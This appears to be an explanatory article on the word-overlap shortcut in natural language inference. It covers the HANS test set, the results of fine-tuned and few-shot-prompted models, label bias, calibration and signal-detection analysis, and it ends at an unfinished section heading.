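# Few-shot prompting and the word-overlap shortcut in natural language inference

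## Natural language inference and the overlap shortcuts

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which the system must take as true. Researchers use the task to test language understanding because it requires very little else. The system does not have to write text, look anything up or hold a conversation. "Follows" has a looser sense here than in logic. A hypothesis follows if an ordinary reader of the premise would conclude the hypothesis is most likely true.

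In the usual natural language inference datasets, a hypothesis made up entirely of the premise's words usually follows from the premise, so a system can get most of those pairs right by checking for repeated words and ignoring meaning. Answering "it follows" because the words match is the overlap shortcut, and systems trained on such datasets tend to learn it. Large language models can instead attempt the task from a handful of solved examples in their prompt, with no further training. Whether they avoid the shortcut this way has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on which sentences the test contains and how one counts the mistakes.

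### Three labels and one large dataset

Most natural language inference datasets label each premise and hypothesis pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give an example of each from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me", since they cannot both be true. The premise "okay well i live in Carrollton" and the hypothesis "I have a house in Carrollton" are labeled neutral, since many people live in a town without having a house there. Many tests of the overlap shortcut merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

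Most of the training data in this field comes from MNLI, as do most of the solved examples that researchers put into prompts. To build it, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, had crowd workers read lines from existing texts and write three sentences about each: one definitely correct, one that might be correct and one definitely incorrect. The corpus holds 433,000 pairs in ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, and 392,702 of the pairs form the training set. Four more workers labelled each of the remaining pairs, and the majority label became the official one. All five labels matched on only 58.2% of these pairs, so a fair number of MNLI's answers are matters of judgement.

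### Measuring overlap

Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define word overlap as a proportion:

overlap = (hypothesis words that also occur in the premise) ÷ (all words in the hypothesis)

If the premise is "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" and the hypothesis changes "men" to "women", the label is non-entailment. Eleven of the hypothesis's twelve words, counting "in" twice, still occur in the premise, so the overlap is 11 ÷ 12, or about 0.92. The changed word determines the label but lowers the overlap by only about 0.08.

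The formula does not depend on word order. "The actor paid the judge" has an overlap of 5 ÷ 5 = 1 with "The actor was paid by the judge", although in the second sentence the judge paid the actor.

### Three nested kinds of overlap

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) splits the overlap shortcut into three versions, each a special case of the one before. The overlap is 1 in all three.

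Lexical overlap is the broadest of the overlap shortcuts. A system that relies on it predicts that the hypothesis follows whenever all its words occur in the premise, in any order. This gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain exactly the same words, and only the grammar of the passive shows who paid, so a method that only checks which words occur must give both pairs the same answer.

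A subsequence is an unbroken string of words from the premise. "Tourists helped the lawyer" is a subsequence of "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and follows from it. Similarly, "The lawyer danced" is a subsequence of "The senator near the lawyer danced", but it does not follow, because it was the senator who danced. The string starts partway through "near the lawyer", a phrase attached to the subject, and continues into the verb.

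A constituent is a string of words that forms a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause. "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" contains the clause "the actor slept" and entails it. "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" contains the same clause, but the actor may not have slept. The two premises have nearly the same structure, and the difference lies in the meanings of "before" and "if".

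Every constituent is a subsequence, and every subsequence is a case of lexical overlap, but not the reverse. The kinds also require different knowledge. A model needs to recognize who did what to whom in the passive pairs, while in the constituent pairs it needs to know what words such as "if", "unless", "or", "said" and "probably" commit a speaker to. There is no reason to assume that a model that has mastered the passive pairs has also mastered the constituent pairs.

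### How HANS is built

To test whether a system uses these shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues made a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30 subcases, each built from a fixed sentence construction. Each kind of overlap has ten subcases, five in which the shortcut gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. In one subcase, the premise has the form "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis has the form "The [noun 2] [verb]". For example, "The lawyer by the actor ran" does not entail "The actor ran". Each subcase has 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000, and half of them are entailment.

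The items for each kind of overlap exclude those that also fit a narrower kind. This means that no hypothesis in the lexical overlap part is an unbroken string of words from its premise, so the score on that part covers only hypotheses that rearrange the premise's words.

The sentences use plain vocabulary, with doctors, actors and judges who see, call and help each other. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction. Otherwise a system could reject a pair such as "The student read the book" and "The book read the student" just because books do not read. For items that depend on how a verb behaves, they used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant patterns. Unfamiliar vocabulary therefore cannot explain a failure by a system trained on MNLI.

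HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, instead of three because the line between contradiction and neutral is hard to draw for its sentence pairs. Given the premise "The judge helped the actor," the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge" is strictly neutral, since both could be true, but many readers would take the premise to suggest that the hypothesis is false. Systems trained on three labels still predict one of the three, and both contradiction and neutral count as non-entailment.

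People make mistakes on the test. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample right, after McCoy and colleagues had discarded 105 of 200 participants for missing an obvious control question. Three linguists new to the test got 97%. More importantly, the crowd workers were about equally accurate on entailment items (75%) and non-entailment items (77%), whereas the overlap shortcut would have concentrated their errors in the non-entailment items.

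### Why the score must be split by label

Consider a system that uses the shortcut and nothing else. Every hypothesis in HANS consists of words from its premise, so the system answers "entailment" 30,000 times. It gets all 15,000 entailment items right and all 15,000 non-entailment items wrong:

overall accuracy = ½ × 100% + ½ × 0% = 50%

A coin toss also scores 50%, with about half of the items of each label right. So does a system that always answers "non-entailment", with 0% on the entailment items and 100% on the others. Separate accuracies for the two labels distinguish these systems, while overall accuracy does not. The average of the two is called balanced accuracy. It equals ordinary accuracy on the whole of HANS, where the labels are equally common, but the two measures can differ on a subset with more items of one label.

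Splitting the HANS score by label still leaves one ambiguity. A system that always answers "entailment" scores 100% on the entailment half and 0% on the non-entailment half, and so does a system that checks for overlap. HANS scores can't distinguish the two because the dataset has no low-overlap pairs. For systems trained on MNLI, a constant answer is easy to rule out, because it would score only about 36% on MNLI's own test and these systems score far higher. A prompted model may well favor one label for reasons unrelated to overlap, so a low score on the non-entailment half of HANS is weak evidence of a shortcut until someone has measured that bias.

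### What fine-tuned models did

Prompting was meant to improve on the results of systems that had learned the task from MNLI. The best known of these is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Such models are trained in two stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, using a large body of ordinary text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights further using labelled examples of one task.

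McCoy and colleagues tested BERT and three older systems trained only on MNLI: DA, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads word by word; and SPINN, which uses a parse of the sentence. The four scored between 67% and 84% on MNLI's test set and over 90% on the entailment items of HANS. The table gives the percentage of non-entailment items that these and later models got right. The last column covers all of HANS, including the entailment items.

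| System | Study | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | McCoy and colleagues, first HANS test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | same | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | same | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | same | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |
| BERT, mean of 100 runs | McCoy and colleagues, repeated training | 28 | 5 | 13 | 57 |
| BERT, mean of 3 runs | Ravuru and Srivastava | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
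| RoBERTa, mean of 3 runs | same | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |

In the first test, BERT got none of the plain subject–object swaps right ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"), but it got about half of the clauses under "if" or "unless" right. It therefore does not seem to have applied one rule to every case.

MNLI's training data explains much of the pattern. The training set has 2,158 pairs in which lexical overlap leads to the right answer and 261 in which it leads to the wrong one. The counts are 1,274 and 72 for subsequences, and 1,004 and 58 for constituents. The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which in turn include the constituent counts. In 133 of the 261 pairs where overlap leads to the wrong answer, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can learn a separate rule about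 negation and keep the overlap shortcut.

McCoy and colleagues then retrained the systems on MNLI plus 30,000 new items modelled on HANS. BERT's accuracy rose to nearly 100% on every part of HANS. BERT could already use the grammar, but MNLI had rarely required it. The improvement did not always extend to new constructions, however. When the additions included passives that do not entail their hypothesis but none that do, BERT labelled every entailed passive in the test as not entailed, so it seems to have replaced one shortcut with another.

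A score from a single BERT training run may not be representative. McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 100 times, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier on top. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores on the non-entailed lexical overlap items ranged from 5% to 55%. The subsequence and constituent scores varied less, with maxima of 14% and 24% respectively.

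A recent repetition gave a similar result for BERT. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained it on MNLI in the ordinary way as a baseline for their method of finding and removing shortcuts. It got roughly 10%, 1% and 5% of the non-entailment items right on the three kinds. The first figure is an average over runs that varied by about ten points, and it is near the bottom of the range that the 100 runs covered. RoBERTa, a model of the same design with more extensive pre-training, did far better on rearranged words but still failed most subsequence and constituent items. Both fine-tuned models fall for the shortcut, but to very different degrees, so a prompted model that beats BERT may still do worse than another fine-tuned model.

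Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether overlap drives the answers. They had a language model rewrite MNLI pairs to reduce the overlap while keeping the correct label, and compared the classifier's probability for "entailment" before and after. The probability fell significantly for each of three overlap features, in both BERT and RoBERTa. The size of the drop is an upper estimate, because the rewriting also changes other things about a sentence, and a human reviewer judged that 5 of 50 rewritten inference pairs no longer fit their label. The drop is still better evidence than a low HANS score alone, because the rewriting targets overlap directly.

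Rajaee and colleagues sorted the pairs in SNLI, an older corpus based on image captions, by word overlap and tested BERT fine-tuned on MNLI on them. BERT got 83.0% of non-entailment pairs right when overlap was at least 0.8 but below 1, and only 13.3% when overlap was full. The failure is concentrated at full overlap, which every HANS item has. RoBERTa's accuracy fell similarly, from 92.7% to 17.6%, even though it did better than BERT on HANS.

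### Why prompting might help

A few-shot prompt contains some demonstrations, each a premise and a hypothesis with the correct answer, followed by a pair without an answer. The model continues the text, and the continuation counts as its answer. Nobody trains the model on the task, so its weights stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the method widely known with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They also call it in-context learning. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, whereas fine-tuning takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. A prompt with an instruction and no demonstrations is called zero-shot.

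Chain-of-thought prompting is a variant of few-shot prompting that adds worked steps to the demonstrations, so that the model writes out its own intermediate steps, the chain of thought, before it answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) report gains in arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning. This leaves open whether the steps help with a sentence pair like the one about the senator and the lawyer.

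Brown and colleagues, citing the HANS study, give a reason to expect few-shot prompting to avoid the overlap shortcut. A large, flexible model can learn almost any regularity in its training data. If that data is narrow, some of the regularities will be accidents of how people collected it, and a model fine-tuned on the data will learn those too. The overlap shortcut in MNLI fits this description well. A prompted model is not fine-tuned, so it has much less opportunity to overfit a narrow dataset and can rely on what it learned from a far broader range of text.

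The premise about fine-tuning is well supported, especially by BERT's improvement after its training data changed. The conclusion about prompting is less certain. Brown and colleagues note, for the zero-shot case, that a misleading correlation could run throughout the pre-training text, and leaving out fine-tuning would not remove it. Demonstrations are also data, and they usually come from MNLI. By the counts above, only about 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs have full lexical overlap, so roughly one in sixteen random prompts of ten demonstrations would contain such a pair. The rest would not show whether the shortcut works at full overlap, so the model would have to rely on what it had already learned.

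*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), the report on a model three times the size of GPT-3, repeats the argument that a model should not overfit to narrow data if its weights are not updated. The report tests this claim using HANS.

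## How a prompted model arrives at an answer, and its lean towards one label

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To get a judgment about two sentences from such a model, researchers write the problem so that the next word is the answer. A prompt with two demonstrations might look like this:

```
Before the actor slept, the senator ran.
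Question: The actor slept. True or False?
Answer: True

The actor was paid by the judge.
Question: The actor paid the judge. True or False?
Answer: False

The senator near the lawyer danced.
Question: The lawyer danced. True or False?
Answer:
```

"True" stands for entailment and "False" for non-entailment. The last pair is the test item, and its correct answer is "False". Suppose the model gives "True" a probability of 0.42 and "False" 0.28, with the remaining 0.30 spread over words such as "Yes" or "The". The evaluation program ignores the other words, picks the more probable of the two labels and records "entailment", which is an error here. Dividing both probabilities by their sum, 0.70, rescales them to 0.60 and 0.40. The program would also record "entailment" if they were 0.51 and 0.49.

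The alternative is to let the model write freely and then search its text for a label. Researchers need this method when a company does not release its model's probabilities. In *Task Calibration*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried both methods without demonstrations. Mistral-7B, a small open model, scored 66.4% on MNLI when they compared probabilities and 59.2% when they searched its text. On CB, an inference set with only 56 test items, it scored 60.7% with probabilities and 73.2% with text. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore come from how each study read the model's answers.

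### The first test of a prompted model on HANS

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* published the first HANS scores for a prompted model. Microsoft and NVIDIA had trained the 530-billion-weight model on 270 billion tokens of text. The prompts followed the layout above. The researchers tested the model on all 30,000 HANS items and took the demonstrations from a separate set built from the same sentence constructions. Unless they state otherwise, no demonstration came from the subcase of the item being tested.

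Accuracy rose from 51.6% without demonstrations to 70.2% with two. The average combined probability of the two answer words, "True" and "False", also rose, from 70% to 100%, and the study attributes the improvement to this rise. That can only be part of the explanation, because the model's answer depends only on how these two words compare. Shifting probability to them from other words changes an answer only if they gain unequally.

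The study also reports that without demonstrations the model strongly favored one of the two labels, probably because of its pre-training text. The first two demonstrations reduced this label lean (a tendency to give one answer whatever the sentences mean). On a test where both labels are equally common, a strong lean keeps accuracy near 50% even if the model can partly tell the items apart, which is consistent with the 51.6%.

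### Label mix and label order

The demonstrations can also make a model lean towards whichever label is more common in the prompt. The Megatron-Turing researchers varied the share of each label in the prompt. When few of the demonstrations were non-entailment pairs (which the researchers call the "positive" class), the model was much less likely to answer "non-entailment". The probability of that answer rose quickly as the share of those pairs grew.

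With two demonstrations, using only entailment pairs raised accuracy from 70.2% to 73%. Such a prompt pushes the answers towards entailment, which should help only if the model had been answering "non-entailment" too often. This is odd because the test was designed to catch the opposite mistake, and the same study reports that the model's biases at first made it very susceptible to the overlap shortcuts, which produce too many "entailment" answers. Perhaps the model leaned towards entailment without demonstrations, and two ordinary demonstrations overcorrected it. Entailment pairs might also have helped the model tell the items apart. The study does not split its two-demonstration scores by label, so both explanations are guesses.

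The order of the demonstrations also affects accuracy. The Megatron-Turing model did best when the researchers shuffled or alternated the labels instead of grouping them. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of order on a different task, using a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Reversing two demonstrations reduced its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. When three positive demonstrations were followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "Negative", so the last label had more influence than the majority label.

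Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of answer words can also make a model lean towards one label. On a dataset with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and it generally gave a label more often if it was a common word. A model may likewise favour "True" or "False" before it sees the input.

These effects make HANS studies harder to compare, because the studies choose their demonstrations differently. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) describes a test of three open models with three MNLI demonstrations, one for each label. If the three were chosen at random instead, and the labels were equally common, only two prompts in nine would contain every label. Even a prompt with one demonstration of each label has to put some label last, and it has twice as many non-entailment demonstrations as entailment ones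 when contradiction and neutral are counted together as non-entailment.

### Moving the threshold

Choosing the more probable of two labels means answering "entailment" when the rescaled probability of "True" is above 0.5. Zhao and colleagues show a film-review prompt for which this threshold works poorly. GPT-3 gave many negative reviews a high probability of "Positive", but it generally gave positive reviews an even higher one. With a threshold of 0.68, it would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

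Finding the best threshold takes labelled examples, and people often use few-shot prompting because they have hardly any. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose contextual calibration, which estimates the lean from the prompt alone. They keep the demonstrations and replace the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Ideally the model would give both labels 50%. With one two-demonstration prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction is

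q = Wp + b, with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p is the list of rescaled label probabilities for the real test item, p_cf is the same list for the content-free input, and the answer is the label with the largest value in q. The matrix W is diagonal, so the formula divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. In the example, the answer is "Positive" if its probability divided by 0.618 is larger than the other label's probability divided by 0.382, which is true exactly when the probability of "Positive" is above 0.618. With two labels, the method therefore moves the threshold for each label from 0.5 to that label's content-free probability.

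*Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) writes the same correction as a subtraction from the log-odds, the logarithm of one label's probability divided by the other's:

corrected log-odds = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − log(0.618 ÷ 0.382) = log(p ÷ (1 − p)) − 0.48

Calibration subtracts the same number for every item tested with that prompt, so it can change how many items get the answer "entailment", but not which items the model rates as more likely to be entailed. If a model rates "The lawyer danced", which does not follow, above a sentence that does, no threshold will label both correctly.

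Calibration has improved accuracy unevenly on inference tasks. Across all their tasks, Zhao and colleagues report improvements of up to 30 percentage points. On RTE, a two-label inference set that they also phrase as a "True or False?" question, calibration with four demonstrations raised the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 44.0% to 54.5%. For the 175-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 60.4% with four demonstrations but fell from 66.2% to 65.5% with eight.

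Contextual calibration can also make results much worse. When Li and colleagues applied it without demonstrations, Mistral-7B improved slightly on MNLI, from 66.4% to 66.9%, but Phi-3-mini, another small model, fell from 58.9% to 36.6%. One possible reason is that "N/A" is an unusual input, so a model's response to it may be a poor guide to its lean on real sentences. If "N/A" replaces both the premise and the hypothesis, the two are also identical, so the input is not neutral with respect to word overlap.

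A single correction per prompt also cannot remove a lean that changes from item to item. Li and colleagues gave Mistral-7B only the premise or only the hypothesis. Nothing follows from a missing premise, so the answer should always have been "not entailment", but the model often gave the other label. On SciTail, a set of science questions, more than 90% of its errors on complete pairs matched its answer to the hypothesis alone. Their own method, task calibration, scores each label y as

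p(y | both) × log[p(y | both)² ÷ (p(y | premise) × p(y | hypothesis))]

where p(y | both) is the label's probability given the complete pair and the other two are its probabilities given one sentence. The score favors labels that become more likely when the model has both sentences. It improved on the uncorrected answers in all 13 datasets for both models. It is not aimed at the overlap shortcut, however. Overlap exists only between two sentences, so the single-sentence probabilities contain no trace of it to divide out.

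Neither group tested its method on HANS, but the Megatron-Turing researchers shifted the threshold there and used more demonstrations, which together raised accuracy from 70.2% to 78.6%. Because they changed both, the gain does not measure the effect of the threshold alone.

### Measuring discrimination and lean separately

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, has separate measures for how well someone tells two kinds of case apart and how readily they give one answer. For inference, let H be the share of entailment items that the model labels "entailment", and F the share of non-entailment items to which it wrongly gives the same label. Then

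d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. The value d′ (read "d prime") measures discrimination, and it is zero if the model answers "entailment" equally often on both kinds of item. The value c measures the lean. It is negative if the model leans towards answering "entailment" and positive if it leans away from it.

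Take two invented models tested on equal numbers of items with each label:

| Model | Entailment items right | Non-entailment items right | H | F | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 70% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| B | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 70% | 1.28 | +0.64 |

Models A and B tell the items apart equally well and differ only in their threshold for choosing between the labels. Judged by non-entailment score alone, model A seems to rely on the shortcut and model B seems nearly immune to it. If model A's threshold were moved until c was zero, the formulas predict that it would score about 74% on each label. Its balanced accuracy would rise by four points without the model learning anything new about grammar. A change of prompt can produce a small gain in the same way.

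Real models also differ in this way. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss a benchmark in which a model must decide whether to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it should not have.

The measure c combines how much evidence a model needs before it says that an action is right with any tendency to answer "No". Dong and colleagues also separate the two. In a test of their own, they asked whether using a tool was wise and then whether it was a mistake, which reversed the meaning of "No". If t is the model's real threshold and b its preference for "No", the normal question measures t + b and the reversed question t − b. The average of the two gives t, and half the difference gives b.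 In four of the 16 models they tested this way, the preference for "No" explained nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious without it. An inference test could use the same method by asking whether the hypothesis fails to follow, so that "False" would mean entailment.

The formulas for both measures assume that the model's internal evidence varies equally widely for both kinds of item. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested this assumption on models judging whether answers were correct. It measured a slope that should be 1 if the assumption holds, and found values between 0.52 and 0.84. So d′ is an approximation, and it is least reliable when comparing models with very different leans. The formulas also give infinite values when H or F is exactly 0 or 1. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a study of when models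 refuse requests, avoids this with the log-linear correction, which adds half an item to the numerator of each rate and one item to its denominator.

After the researchers shifted the Megatron-Turing model's scores to counteract its lean, almost no lean remained across HANS as a whole. Averaging the study's subcase accuracies with 32 demonstrations, the model got 74.6% of entailment items and 76.2% of non-entailment items right, which gives a d′ of about 1.38 and a c of about 0.03. Accuracy still differed a good deal between subcases.

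### Why HANS cannot identify the source of a lean

A c near zero on HANS does not mean that the model has stopped using overlap. One can think of the log-odds that a model gives to "entailment" as a sum:

log-odds = evidence from the meaning + general lean + effect of overlap

Real models may not simply add these terms, but the sum shows why the last two, the general lean and the effect of overlap, are hard to separate. HANS has no low-overlap items, so both terms are present in every item. If together they add 2 to the log-odds, the HANS scores would be the same whether the general lean contributed all of it, overlap did, or each contributed half. Reporting d′ and c instead of accuracy does not separate them, because c measures their combined effect.

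Threshold shifts have the same problem, because a threshold chosen on HANS cancels the general lean and the average effect of overlap together. If a model had no general lean but relied heavily on overlap, the shift would improve its HANS score but make it answer "non-entailment" too often on pairs with little overlap. The 78.6% therefore shows that the Megatron-Turing model could tell many of the items apart, but not that it relied less on overlap than before.

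To separate a model's general lean towards "entailment" from the effect of word overlap, researchers need low-overlap items with the same prompt and label words. Answers to these items show the general lean. If the model is more likely to answer "entailment" on high-overlap items, the difference is the effect of overlap. The comparison works best if the two groups of items are otherwise alike, since sentence length or odd phrasing could also shift the answers.

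### A model that answered "entailment" every time

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests models on a collection called Shortcut Suite. It has 3,000 HANS items for each of three kinds of overlap, half of them entailment, and 3,000 ordinary MNLI items split equally among the three labels. Given few-shot prompts with three random MNLI demonstrations, ChatGLM3-6B, an open model with about 6 billion weights, got 100% of the HANS entailment items and 0% of the non-entailment items right for all three kinds of overlap.

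With H and F both at 1, the model appears to rely completely on the overlap shortcut, but it would get the same scores if it always answered "entailment". These rates give a d′ of zero and, after the log-linear correction, a c of about −3.4 for each kind. The value of c depends on the size of the test and would be even lower with more items.

The MNLI results suggest that ChatGLM3-6B tends to answer "entailment" whatever the item. With the same kind of prompt, it got 35.6% of the items right, and always answering "entailment" would get 33.3%. Yuan and colleagues also made three altered versions of these items, adding irrelevant phrases to some and rewriting the premises of others in the style of the Bible, and the model scored between 32.5% and 34.7% on them. Random guessing would also score about a third, so these scores alone do not prove that it kept answering "entailment". However, it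 gave only that answer on HANS, and without demonstrations it already leaned towards "entailment" on the ordinary MNLI items. The simplest explanation is a general lean towards that label. The model may also use word overlap, but its HANS scores are not evidence that it does.

The demonstrations seem to have made the lean worse. Without them, ChatGLM3-6B got 75.4% of the entailment items and 41.7% of the non-entailment items right on lexical overlap. This gives a d′ of 0.48 and a c of −0.45, so the model leaned towards entailment but could partly distinguish the two kinds of item. Three random demonstrations may all have the same label, or the last may be labelled "entailment", and either could bias a weak model towards a single answer. Yuan and colleagues do not list the labels in their prompts, so we cannot check whether this happened.

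LLaMA2-Chat-70B, a much larger open model from Meta, had nearly the same HANS scores with demonstrations. For each kind of overlap, it got at least 99.6% of the entailment items right and at most 3.6% of the non-entailment items. But it scored 57.8% on the ordinary MNLI items, far more than it could have by always giving the same answer. It must have told many ordinary pairs apart, so something about the HANS items made it answer "entailment" almost every time. Overlap is the obvious candidate, although HANS sentences also differ from MNLI's in being short, artificial and sometimes odd.

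## Which kinds of overlap still mislead few-shot models

LLaMA2-Chat-70B failed on all three kinds of HANS overlap alike, but the few-shot models in two other studies failed mainly on subsequences and constituents, where the hypothesis appears word for word inside the premise. For example, they often accepted "The managers heard the secretary" after "The managers heard the secretary resigned". They made far fewer mistakes on plain lexical overlap, where the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. Given "The senators mentioned the artist", they nearly always rejected "The artist mentioned the senators".

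*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* provides the most detailed evidence, listing accuracies for all 30 subcases. The model's prompt contained 32 demonstrations, and the researchers re-centred its predictions to counteract its tendency to favour particular labels. The table averages the five subcases in each group. A positive c means that the model was biased against answering "entailment", and a negative c means that it was biased towards it.

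| Kind of overlap | Entailment items right | Non-entailment items right | All items answered "entailment" | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 64% | 98% | 33% | 2.32 | +0.81 |
| Subsequence | 84% | 61% | 62% | 1.27 | −0.36 |
| Constituent | 76% | 70% | 53% | 1.24 | −0.09 |

The 98% score on non-entailment items overstates how well the model handles lexical overlap. Half of the lexical overlap items are entailment, but the model answered "entailment" on only a third of all the items, so it rejected many correct hypotheses along with the incorrect ones. Signal detection formulas predict that a model with the same d′ but no bias toward either label would get about 88% right on each label. The same calculation gives about 74% for subsequences and 73% for constituents. The model is therefore better at lexical overlap by about 14 points, rather than the 27 to 37 points that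 the non-entailment scores suggest.

The differences in c between the three groups must come from something about the sentences. The prompts and answer words were of the same kind throughout, so a general lean towards one label would have pushed the answers the same way in every group. Instead, the model was reluctant to answer "entailment" in one group and too ready to in another.

### The easiest and the hardest constructions

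In the lexical overlap cases, the model got 97.5% of the plain subject–object swaps right. Its lowest non-entailment score in this group was 94.7%, for passives such as "The senators were helped by the managers" with the hypothesis "The senators helped the managers". Fine-tuned BERT got none of either construction right.

The two lowest non-entailment scores are both for subsequences, and both are below the 50% expected by chance. The model got 47.1% right on past participles such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which does not entail "The senators paid in the office". Here "paid" means "who were paid", so the senators received the money. The lowest of all 30 scores was 26.2%, for sentences like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", where "the secretary" at first looks like the object of "heard" but is the subject of "resigned".

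With 1,000 items per subcase, sampling error is at most about three points either way. The group averages are less reliable because each covers only five constructions. Without the "heard the secretary" items, the subsequence average would rise from 61% to 70%, the same as the constituent average. This model's results are therefore weak evidence that subsequences are harder than constituents in general.

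The Megatron-Turing researchers were surprised that the model often rejected an inference few people would hesitate over. "The artist admired the professors and the manager" entails "The artist admired the manager", but the model accepted only 45.6% of such hypotheses. Another subcase pairs premises of the same form with hypotheses that do not follow, such as "The doctors advised the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents advised the tourists". The model accepted only 0.7% of those. The two rates give a d′ of about 2.35, as good as for lexical overlap as a whole, so the low acceptance rate for valid hypotheses does not mean that the model could not understand "and". It could tell the two cases apart, but its threshold for answering "entailment" was too high.

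### The same gap with demonstrations from MNLI

The Megatron-Turing demonstrations were HANS-style sentences. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, took eight demonstrations from MNLI instead, so the demonstrations included none of HANS's odd sentences. Each test item gives a premise, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor", and asks whether it is "definitely true" that the lawyer advised the actor, to which the model answers "Yes" or "No". They tested ten models on 600 items each, 100 for every combination of label and kind of overlap. They also tried prompts with written reasoning, which often made the models more likely to accept false hypotheses. The results below come from prompts without written reasoning, for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023 version), Google's PaLM (540 billion weights) and Meta's Llama 2 (70 billion weights).

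| Model | Label | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Entailment | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Non-entailment | 94% | 48% | 49% |
| PaLM | Entailment | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| PaLM | Non-entailment | 97% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 2 | Entailment | 84% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | Non-entailment | 99% | 78% | 27% |

GPT-4 and PaLM did well on both labels of the lexical overlap items, so their high non-entailment scores need little discounting, unlike the Megatron-Turing model's. Llama 2's 99% needs some, because the model also rejected 16% of the correct hypotheses. On the other two kinds of overlap, all three models accepted nearly every correct hypothesis but also a large share of the false ones. The study's seven other models also had their highest non-entailment scores on lexical overlap, although GPT-3 scored only one point higher there than on its next-best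 kind.

With only 100 items per score, some of the smaller differences may be chance. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the standard error is 5 points, so a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. The interval extends about 5 points either way for a score of 94%, and 9 for a score of 27%. GPT-4's fall from 94% to 48% is far too large to be sampling error. Its 48% and PaLM's 57% on subsequences may not differ, but PaLM's own drop from 57% to 27% is very probably real. These intervals account only for the choice of test items, and a different set of eight demonstrations might have moved the scores further. Each group of 100 items covers five constructions, so the study has too few items per construction to show which ones caused the errors.

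The relative difficulty of the two copied kinds varies by model. PaLM and Llama 2 did much worse on constituents than on subsequences, GPT-4 did equally badly on both, and the Megatron-Turing model did somewhat better on constituents. The only pattern common to all of them is the performance gap between rearranged and copied hypotheses.

Llama 2 scored 99% on lexical overlap, but LLaMA2-Chat-70B failed almost completely in the test by Yuan and colleagues. The two models have the same size and pre-training, but the second was also trained for conversation. The prompts differed too. One used three random demonstrations and the other used eight, and the wording "definitely true" may have encouraged a stricter reading. Neither study varied these differences one at a time, so the cause is unknown. Few-shot prompting does not protect every model from lexical overlap, though it seems to protect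 most of the models here.

### Does copying itself make "entailment" more likely?

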